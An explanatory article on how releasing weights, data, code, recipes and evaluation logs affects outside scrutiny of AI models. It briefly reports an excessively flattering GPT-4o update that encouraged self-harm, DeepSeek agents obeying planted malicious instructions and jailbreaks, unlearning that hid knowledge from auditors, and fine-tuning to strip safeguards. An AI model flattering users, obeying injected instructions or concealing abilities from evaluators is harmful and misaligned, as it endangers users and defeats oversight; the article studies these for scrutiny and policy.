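# Openness in AI by component: what releasing weights, data, code, training recipes and evaluation logs each allows outsiders to check

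## What an AI release consists of, and what outside scrutiny is

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They collect text, write software, run that software for weeks on specialised chips, test the resulting model and release it to users. Each stage produces artifacts, which the developer can publish, show to a few people or keep private. The five that matter most to outsiders are the model's weights, its training data, the code, the training recipe and the evaluation logs. Developers decide separately how to handle each one, and they seldom treat all five the same way. These choices largely determine how far external scrutiny can go. External scrutiny is the examination of a model, or of a developer's claims about it, by people the developer does not employ.

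### From raw text to a product

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the American non-profit that released it in November 2025, published what it made at every stage. The first stage was pretraining, which used text from Dolma 3, a dataset of web pages, scientific literature and code that Ai2 (2025) released in full. The dataset contains 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training code had the model predict each next token in this text and adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more likely. The weights determine how the model turns input into output. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

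A pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly until it is post-trained. Ai2 post-trained Olmo 3 first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation), and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards answers that pass a check. These steps need their own data, and the announcement on Business Wire names a suite of datasets called Dolci. Each step also produced a checkpoint that anyone can download. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, loaded the full series of Olmo 3 checkpoints, from base model to finished assistant. Pretraining can have several parts too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists a main run, a mid-training run and an extension to longer texts, followed by the same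 three post-training steps, with a checkpoint for each of the six.

A model also depends on choices that its data and code leave open, such as how much mathematics to mix in with the web pages, which data to train on first, how much to adjust the model at each step and which answers to reward. The training recipe is the account of these choices. It is often scattered across a technical report, configuration files and training logs, which record details such as how the model's error fell over time. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* post lists both the logs and a detailed report as part of that release.

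The developer then tests the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and usually reports a score for each. The evaluation log is the full record of a test run: the instructions, the model's steps and its calls to tools such as a web browser, its answer and the grade. Ai2 publishes OLMES, its software for running the tests, so that others can repeat them. This is useful, but the software alone doesn't show what happened in the original runs.

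A company that turns a model into a product adds further layers around it. In the law review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) trace a single request through these layers. The user's words pass through safety filters, and the model receives them together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The model then produces an output, and the servers add an entry to the usage records. Two products with identical weights can behave quite differently because of these layers, so a researcher who studies downloaded weights may miss problems that arise in the product.

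### Open, transparent and accessible

An artifact is open if anyone can get a copy. A developer is transparent about an artifact if the developer describes it, whether or not anyone else can get a copy. An artifact is accessible if selected people can use it, perhaps under contract or on the developer's own machines.

A developer often provides openness, transparency or access without the others, as some cases in Nobel and colleagues show. The French company Mistral put the weights of its Mistral 7B model online, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, declined to give details of the training or the data because the field was so competitive. Meta provides minimal transparency about the data behind Llama 4, describing it as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI let the UK's AI Safety Institute test its o1 model before launch, which gave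 that body access but opened nothing to anyone else.

Nobel and colleagues define openness as the degree to which components are transparent, accessible to outsiders and inclusive of diverse contributors. Combining these ideas may be harmless in a broad argument about policy, but it is a problem for scrutiny, because a description is another claim by the developer, and checking it usually requires the artifact.

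The word "open" can mean different things even for models that anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for those that also come with training data and code. The latter are also called "fully open". Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their data. The developers of DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes reports, published its weights, data and code, but they started from someone else's open-weight model, whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully available. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) therefore does not count DR Tulu as fully open. That seems right, since an outsider can retrace only the final stage of its training. Some open artifacts are also gated, which typically means that users must fill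 in a form or accept terms before downloading them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model with public data, code and weights, mentions gating for its post-training checkpoints.

Cost can put an open artifact out of reach. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "access" in a practical sense that covers money, technical ease and usefulness. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at reduced numerical precision. At about $25,000 each, the chips come to $200,000 before servers, and the figure rises to $300,000 at the original precision. Renting avoids the upfront cost, but a university group may still be unable to do much with a model it can download.

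### How far inside an examiner can get

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what an examiner can see and do:

- Black-box access: the examiner sends inputs and reads outputs, as any user does.
- Grey-box access: the examiner also sees some internals, for instance the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
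- White-box access: the examiner has the weights, the activations (intermediate values that the model computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and can train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access: the examiner gets what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the findings of the developer's own tests.

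White-box access and outside-the-box access are separate, and neither includes the other. Anyone who downloads open weights has white-box access to the model but may know nothing about its data. Casper and colleagues tabulate which techniques each kind of access permits. In their table, an examiner with full white-box access cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods, and one with only outside-the-box access cannot query the model. They also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the examiner can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights.

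The meaning of "white-box access" varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code in it, so a report that auditors had "white-box access" is ambiguous unless it lists what they could examine. The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, while Casper and colleagues call it insufficient. Both can be right, because an auditor who queries the live system gets evidence about the system people use, including its filters, but cannot tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one with a good filter.

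### What outsiders do with what they get

According to Casper and colleagues, most voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models up to early 2024 tested little besides behaviour. Auditors asked the model questions or tried to provoke harmful answers, then judged the responses. These tests are limited because they cover only the inputs the auditors choose, which are a small fraction of those possible. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault.

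Some researchers study a model's weights and activations to learn how it arrives at an answer, or train it a little further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Others search the training data for problems, for example private records or copies of questions that developers later use as tests. Reproducing training is the most laborious kind of scrutiny, because researchers have to build the model again, or a smaller model like it, to see whether the same behaviour appears. Re-checking a reported score can be as simple as reading the log to see whether the grader marked the answers correctly.

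Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. With the training data, investigators could see whether the developer had included enough night scenes and enough people like her. With the weights, they could look for a tendency to give some pedestrians less priority. The car's logs might show whether the system detected her at all, took her for a shadow or braked too late. Investigators could not learn this from the weights or training data, however much access they had.

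### From "open source" to components

Much of the debate is still about whether a model is open or closed. The question comes from open source software, where it has a fairly clear answer. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can read what a program does, change it and rebuild it. Licences set the legal terms. Permissive ones such as MIT require little beyond credit, while "copyleft" ones such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Policymakers then used access to source code as a stand-in for openness in procurement, antitrust and liability, as Nobel and colleagues recount.

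No single part of a language model plays the role that source code plays in ordinary software. The model's code sets out how to train and run it but reveals little about what it will do. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the dataset should count as the source code, or whether the model itself is what people would want in order to make changes. They don't settle the question, and both answers have problems. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and deleting a document from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from a trained model unless the model is trained again.

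Nobel and colleagues have two further objections to the analogy. The first is that volunteers and academics built open source software partly out of conviction, whereas Meta gave away Llama's weights partly to undercut rivals who charge for theirs. A 2020 survey that they cite weakens this contrast, because 48.7% of contributors to open source projects said their employer paid them for the work. The second, stronger objection is that programmers can open the source code they write, but the chips, data and models behind an AI system belong to different companies, none of which can open the whole system.

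The first step away from the open-or-closed binary was to describe degrees of openness. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. DeepMind's Gopher was fully closed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months in 2019. BLOOM, the work of more than 1,000 researchers, was fully open. Solaiman also sorted what developers release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse risk, and components that help them replicate the model. For example, the original training data belongs in the risk analysis group but is also needed to rebuild the same model.

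However, the six levels barely reflect this sorting. Those up to "downloadable" describe ways of accessing the model, and the other components enter only at the final level. A developer that published its data but withheld its weights would have no obvious place among them.

The framework of Basdevant and colleagues came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University convened in February 2024, with over 40 researchers, company staff and advocates. It divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with subdivisions. The weights, for example, include intermediate checkpoints and the reward models that some developers use in post-training. The framework also covers the larger system around the model, including the infrastructure beneath it and the product on top. Documentation, safeguards and licensing are attributes that any component can have. The training recipe has no category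 of its own, and pretraining settings are listed under code. The datasets include test questions and test prompts, but the framework doesn't list records of test runs. Basdevant and colleagues note that spacing, punctuation and capitalisation in a prompt can change a model's results. The framework is deliberately descriptive and, unlike the Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition, sets no threshold for calling a model open.

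Nobel and colleagues go furthest in dividing AI into components. They use the term "differential openness" to describe an AI system as having eight components, each with its own spectrum from closed to open. Any real system combines a particular position on each spectrum. Only some of the eight components are artifacts in the sense used above.

| Component | What it covers | Nearest of the five artifacts |
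|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | None |
| Data | Datasets for training, fine-tuning and testing, and how people selected them | Training data |
| Source code | Code for training and for running the model | Code |
| Model weights | The numbers that training fixes | Weights |
| System prompts | Standing instructions in the deployed product | None |
| Operational control and records | Filters, technical reports, model cards, usage logs | Recipe and evaluation logs, in part |
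| Application layer | Interfaces, memory, connections to tools | None |
| Human layer | Researchers, engineers, data labellers, and their freedom to move and publish | None |

The longer list suits its purpose of working out who holds power over AI and what the law might do about it, but for scrutiny, one entry is too broad. "Operational control and records" covers both the model card, a summary that the developer writes for the public, and the logs of what a system did for its users. Outsiders could use the logs to check the developer's account of itself in the model card.

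Nobel and colleagues mainly argue that openness is an instrumental good, neither good nor bad in itself. They want policymakers to ask "What is open, how open is it, and to what end?", and they weigh the answers against four aims: safety, innovation and economic growth, democratic access and control, and national security. Opening a component can both serve and damage the same aim. Public error logs help investigators find out why a system failed, but they also show attackers its weak spots. Public weights let independent experts look inside a model, but a developer that later finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies. The components also limit one another, so an open-weight model that runs only on a few companies' chips is less open in practice than its licence suggests. These arguments do not settle how open any given component should be, and Nobel and colleagues present the legal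 part of their article as a research agenda.

They also surveyed ten well-known models, most of them from 2025. Six had public weights. One of those six, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, came with its training code and part of its data, and the developers of the other nine kept both private. None published continuing logs or performance metrics from use. Newer releases are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, asks for. Some models are fully open, and the gap in ability is modest. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-weight base model scores within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. But for most of the models that outsiders can download, they have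 mainly the weights to work with.

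## Model weights: measuring behaviour and internals directly

Developers release open weights as a set of large files, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, with enough code to load them. Anyone with suitable hardware then has white-box access to the model, and the developer cannot monitor or stop what they do with it. This unsupervised access makes open weights very useful for scrutiny, but it is also the main objection to releasing them.

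### What a downloaded copy allows

A company can change a hosted model at any time, so a researcher who returns to it after six months may be testing a different model. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a second team can repeat an experiment on exactly the model the first team used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which was better for users, but outsiders could no longer use the updated model to study what had gone wrong.

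Researchers with their own copy of the weights also avoid the host's rules. Companies that serve models cap the number of queries and can suspend accounts, sometimes for the tests a safety researcher wants to run. Researchers who use their own machines are limited by their hardware instead. Evaluators can also keep test questions private from the developer by running the weights locally rather than sending the questions to the developer's server.

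To look inside a model, researchers add code that saves its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. They might do this for thousands of true and false statements, then look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two. Finding a pattern is weak evidence, because the model may not use it to produce its answers. To test this, they change those activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change. Researchers who see only the model's outputs can't record or change its activations. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

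Conclusions about a model's internals still need care. A popular idea is that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat this as a hypothesis about the specific models and interventions tested. Such a hypothesis is unlikely to become firmer unless other teams can repeat the analysis on the same model and then on different ones, which open weights allow.

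Fine-tuning is the most intrusive test. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or its safety training may be suppressing it. Researchers can train the model briefly on related material and test it again. If the skill appears after far less training than learning it from scratch would take, the model probably already had it. This approach features heavily in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that deliberately modifying the model gives a tighter estimate. They cite "unlearning" techniques, which developers use to delete hazardous knowledge. Some of these turned out to hide the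 knowledge rather than remove it, and an auditor who could only ask the model questions might well have reported that it was gone.

Failing to bring out an ability through fine-tuning proves less than succeeding does, because another team with better data or more computing power might still bring it out.

### Calculating a probability instead of sampling

The gain from exact log-probabilities is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with a certain passage with probability p. An outsider who can only sample has to keep asking until the passage appears. The chance that it fails to appear in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with confidence c, the outsider needs that chance to be no more than 1 − c, which gives:

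n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1%, it takes 69 tries to have an even chance of seeing the passage at least once, and 299 to have a 95% chance. If p is 0.1%, it takes 693 and 2,995 tries. If p is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about three million tries. Seeing the passage once gives little information about how large p is. If p is 1%, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 tries.

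Someone with the weights can skip the sampling. The model reads the prompt and the passage together, once. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the researcher looks up the one for the token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole passage is the product of these:

p = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

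Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a long product of fractions soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the logarithms add up to 50 × ln 0.9 ≈ −5.27, and p is about 0.5%. Even a 0.5% chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly therefore means that the model gave nearly every token a high probability. The result depends on the settings for choosing tokens, which a researcher with downloaded weights also controls.

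The method is seriously limited because it gives the probability of only one exact wording at a time. Dangerous advice, for example, can be worded in too many ways for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities. To measure how often a model produces this kind of broad behaviour, researchers with the weights still have to sample outputs, although they can do so as often as their hardware allows.

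### Finding books in the weights

Copyright disputes often depend on exact wording. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including well-known titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

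They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. *The Great Gatsby* has roughly 27,000 of these windows. Finding every passage at the threshold by sampling, with 95% confidence for each, would require the model to generate about 81 million continuations, while having the weights reduces the work to about 27,000 probability calculations.

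A model might also produce the right words because they are predictable, so Cooper and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which probably appeared elsewhere in Phi 4's training data. In the second, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these novels, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. These controls are convincing, and they suggest that the 0.1% threshold undercounts memorisation.

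The results varied widely between books. The table shows the share of each book's text in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
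| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books looked like *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Across Books3 as a whole, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages. That average includes a few books that the model had memorised almost in full, though AI companies have used similarly low averages to call memorisation a rare bug. Longer prompts also extracted more text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

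The researchers then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* in one continuous run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it extend its own output 50 tokens at a time, using the most likely continuation they could find. They added a chapter heading whenever the output was about to end. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical.

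Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which holds most of a novel could legally be a derivative work of it, and that each download might then count as distributing a copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. But because memorisation differs so much from book to book, they doubt that authors can sue over it as a single class. A company that publishes its weights also gives plaintiffs the means to build a case, and may face greater liability than a company that keeps the same memorised text on its servers. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they would not protect every open model, because developers' choices, such as whether to remove duplicate texts, affect how much a model memorises.

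### Government tests of downloaded models

Governments also use downloaded weights to test foreign models without relying on the developer. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights locally rather than through vendors' APIs.

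The largest differences were in security. In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When requests were worded to get round refusals using a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's announcement was openly patriotic, quoting the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Sceptics can guard against evaluator bias by downloading the same weights and rerunning the public tests, though CAISI's private tests are harder to check.

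DeepSeek's own results placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. CAISI (2026), relying in important part on private tests, put the gap at about eight months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science test called GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

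The weights allowed CAISI to score V4 Pro reliably but not to determine why it did worse on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, the training data may have contained public test questions, or PortBench may simply be harder for V4 Pro.

Running a model properly takes some care even with the weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It had to use a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, since scores fell by 5–10% without it. It again reproduced some of the developer's scores before running its own tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus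 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own programming test it did significantly worse than the earlier Opus 4.6.

Not having the weights limited what evaluators could test on Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested its hacking ability. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as on earlier open-weight models once the weights were out.

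### What the weights leave hidden

In CAISI's tests of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. Having the weights let CAISI measure this in as many languages as it liked. But CAISI could not tell from the weights whether Moonshot had trained the model to answer this way, or whether the model had picked up the views from Chinese websites or from text written by another model. The final weights combine the effects of every stage of training, with no record of which stage produced which effect.

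Weights are also an unreliable record of the training data. If a model can recite a long and distinctive passage, its training data almost certainly contained that passage, though perhaps in a quotation or a pirated copy somewhere else. But an author who tests a model and finds nothing learns very little about whether the developer used their book. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, yet almost none of that book can be recovered from the model. Searching the dataset would show directly whether a book was in it.

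Outsiders have found ways to learn a little more about training data from weights. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 but said little about the data. The model card describes trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content, with a cutoff of June 2024. A September 2025 article, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked for clues in the embedding matrix, a table in the weights with one row of numbers for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Training software commonly shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step. When a token appears in the training text, its row also gets an update that counteracts the shrinking. A row of very small numbers therefore suggests that the token never appeared in the training text.

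The article identified about 936 such rows, including some for reserved markers that ordinary text does not contain. OpenAI uses closely related token lists for the open model and GPT-5, whose weights are private, so the open weights show which tokens are worth trying on GPT-5. When asked to repeat one rare string of Cyrillic letters, GPT-5 replied with the Malayalam word for "people". The article also concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

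This method recovers only fragments of the training data. A token is at most a word or short phrase, and evidence that a model was trained on it does not identify the source document, website or licence. Nor does it help establish whether a particular article or medical record was in the data. Extending the findings from gpt-oss to GPT-5 also assumes that OpenAI trained the two on similar text.

Testing the released weights also doesn't show how the hosted product behaves. CAISI cautions that tests through Z.ai's own service might have produced different results, particularly for security and safeguards. Its safety comparison used the American models with the filters that the public gets, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as a company would run it on its own servers. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself, but it is less informative about what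 happens to someone who uses Z.ai's app.

### The cost of releasing weights

OpenAI could withdraw the flawed GPT-4o update because every user reached the model through its servers, but it cannot make people delete their copies of gpt-oss. People were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues were writing. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch. Because the original weights stay available, researchers can repeat each other's experiments, but people can also keep using the flawed model.

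Safeguards are also weaker when weights are released, because users can switch off any filter that comes with them and further training can undo a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

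Developers also can no longer see what people do with a model once its weights are public. A company that hosts its model can spot patterns of abuse and close accounts, but neither the developer nor the government has a reliable count of who is running publicly released weights. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that these models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

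### Marginal risk and staged release

Despite these drawbacks, a particular release may not be a mistake. Tse and colleagues judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do. If a new model only matches tools that are already cheap and easy to get, publishing it adds little risk. They set the limit on this risk by weighing together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one because others can modify it.

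The answer puts a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model with basic precautions, should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the only option left is to prepare everyone else for the consequences.

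The risk added by releasing a model's weights is better measured against the strongest model that criminals can already download than against the best closed models. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account, whereas UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks it was tested on. K3 scored 32% on the exploit tasks, a moderate but real increase over the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model for hacking. Compared with the best closed models, K3's release adds little. In 41 attempts it never managed to run arbitrary code on its target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, against six and seven times for the best closed models.

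The choice of baseline is also a problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so claims about marginal risk often still rest on argument rather than measurement.

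Their main example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it in the meantime. A commentator quoted by Baptista and Chen believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date for the requirement.

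Z.ai helped write the framework that presents Z.ai's release as an example to follow, so that endorsement warrants some scepticism. A two-week delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, and it gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release. It does not prevent misuse after the weights are released. Its value depends on whether the developer would cancel after a bad result and on how thoroughly testers can work. If they get only a hosted preview, as with Kimi K3, they may have to omit some tests, and they cannot test how the model behaves after someone modifies it. Testers who receive the weights privately can check this while the developer can still withhold them from the public.

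## Training data: finding what a model learned from

Weights are a patchy record of the text a model was trained on, so outsiders who want to know what that text was usually have to look at the data itself. Few developers publish their training data. Most describe it instead, and what outsiders can check depends on the kind of description.

### Four degrees of disclosure

| What the developer discloses | What an auditor can do with it | What the auditor still cannot do |
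|---|---|---|
| A general description, such as "public and licensed text" | Compare it with how the model behaves | Check whether a given source or document went in |
| A list of sources | Ask who owns the material, and inspect any source that is public | See which documents survived the filtering |
| A searchable index | Look up an exact name, phrase or test question and count the matches | Search by meaning or, usually, draw a random sample |
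| The full corpus with its filtering code | Sample it, run classifiers over it, and rerun the filters to see what they miss | Show that a document caused a behaviour, without further experiments |

OpenAI gave only a general description of the data behind gpt-oss, while Ai2 published the full corpus for Olmo 3. Image datasets are harder to classify as open or closed, because their curators often publish only links to the pictures. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, and some of the images will no longer be there.

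In *Assessing data transparency* (2026), a guide published by the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort divides disclosure slightly differently and identifies who needs each kind. A list of sources mainly helps people work out who holds the rights. Theorists need the exact mixture, anyone trying to replicate the dataset needs the filtering method, and developers who want to build on it need the full dataset. Blankvoort also warns against trusting a dataset's stated licence, since many openly licensed datasets contain copyrighted material.

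Developers often publish their fine-tuning data but keep their pretraining data private, so an auditor has to ask about the two separately. The pretraining data is also far larger. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data for Ai2's OLMo 2 32B Instruct. An auditor can search every post-training example but will often have to sample the pretraining data.

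Post-training data is a better place than pretraining data to look for deliberate instruction. Access to the example answers and preference pairs used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, might have settled whether Moonshot trained it to agree with Communist Party talking points. Checking post-training data isn't enough to rule out private records or test questions, though, because these may be in the pretraining text. If a developer started from someone else's fine-tuned model, the earlier fine-tuning data matters too, and Blankvoort finds that developers who claim full openness often leave out parts of this training history.

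Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but such a description can miss a lot. *Dated Data* (2024) tested these dates by giving models successive versions of the same resource, such as Wikipedia, and finding which version each model predicted best. For many models, the result differed drastically from the stated cutoff. The test needs no access to the training data, but explaining the difference required examining pretraining datasets. Attempts to remove duplicates had gone wrong, and the dates of web crawls did not match the age of the pages in them.

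### Auditing a dataset too big to read

DataComp CommonPool is a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers gathered from the web and released in April 2023 for training image models. The set is too large for people to look through in full, so Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, card numbers and addresses. Many of the flags were false, because the software tends to flag any odd string of digits as an identity number, so people checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's.

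For résumés, Hong and colleagues went further and estimated a total. A keyword search turned up 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 still downloaded. After discarding illegible and obviously fake documents they had 805. They then looked each person up online and kept only the résumés that shared at least three details with a public profile or news article, which left 168. Because the sample was random, the estimate for the whole dataset is simply:

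total ≈ 168 × (12.8 billion / 12.8 million) = 168,000

Another random sample would have given a slightly different count. For rare items the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, here about 13, so an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues widened theirs to between 136,000 and 200,000 because they were making several estimates at once. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for résumés that the keywords missed or people with private profiles, so the true number is probably higher.

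Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's face blurring. The curators had run a face detector over the images so that the download script could blur every face it found. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where the curators' detector had found none, and 854 of these showed real human faces. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that is about 109 million images with unblurred faces, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of the faces are tiny, so the number of people a stranger could recognise is lower. Outsiders needed access to the images to test the blurring, because a statement that faces had been blurred would not have been enough.

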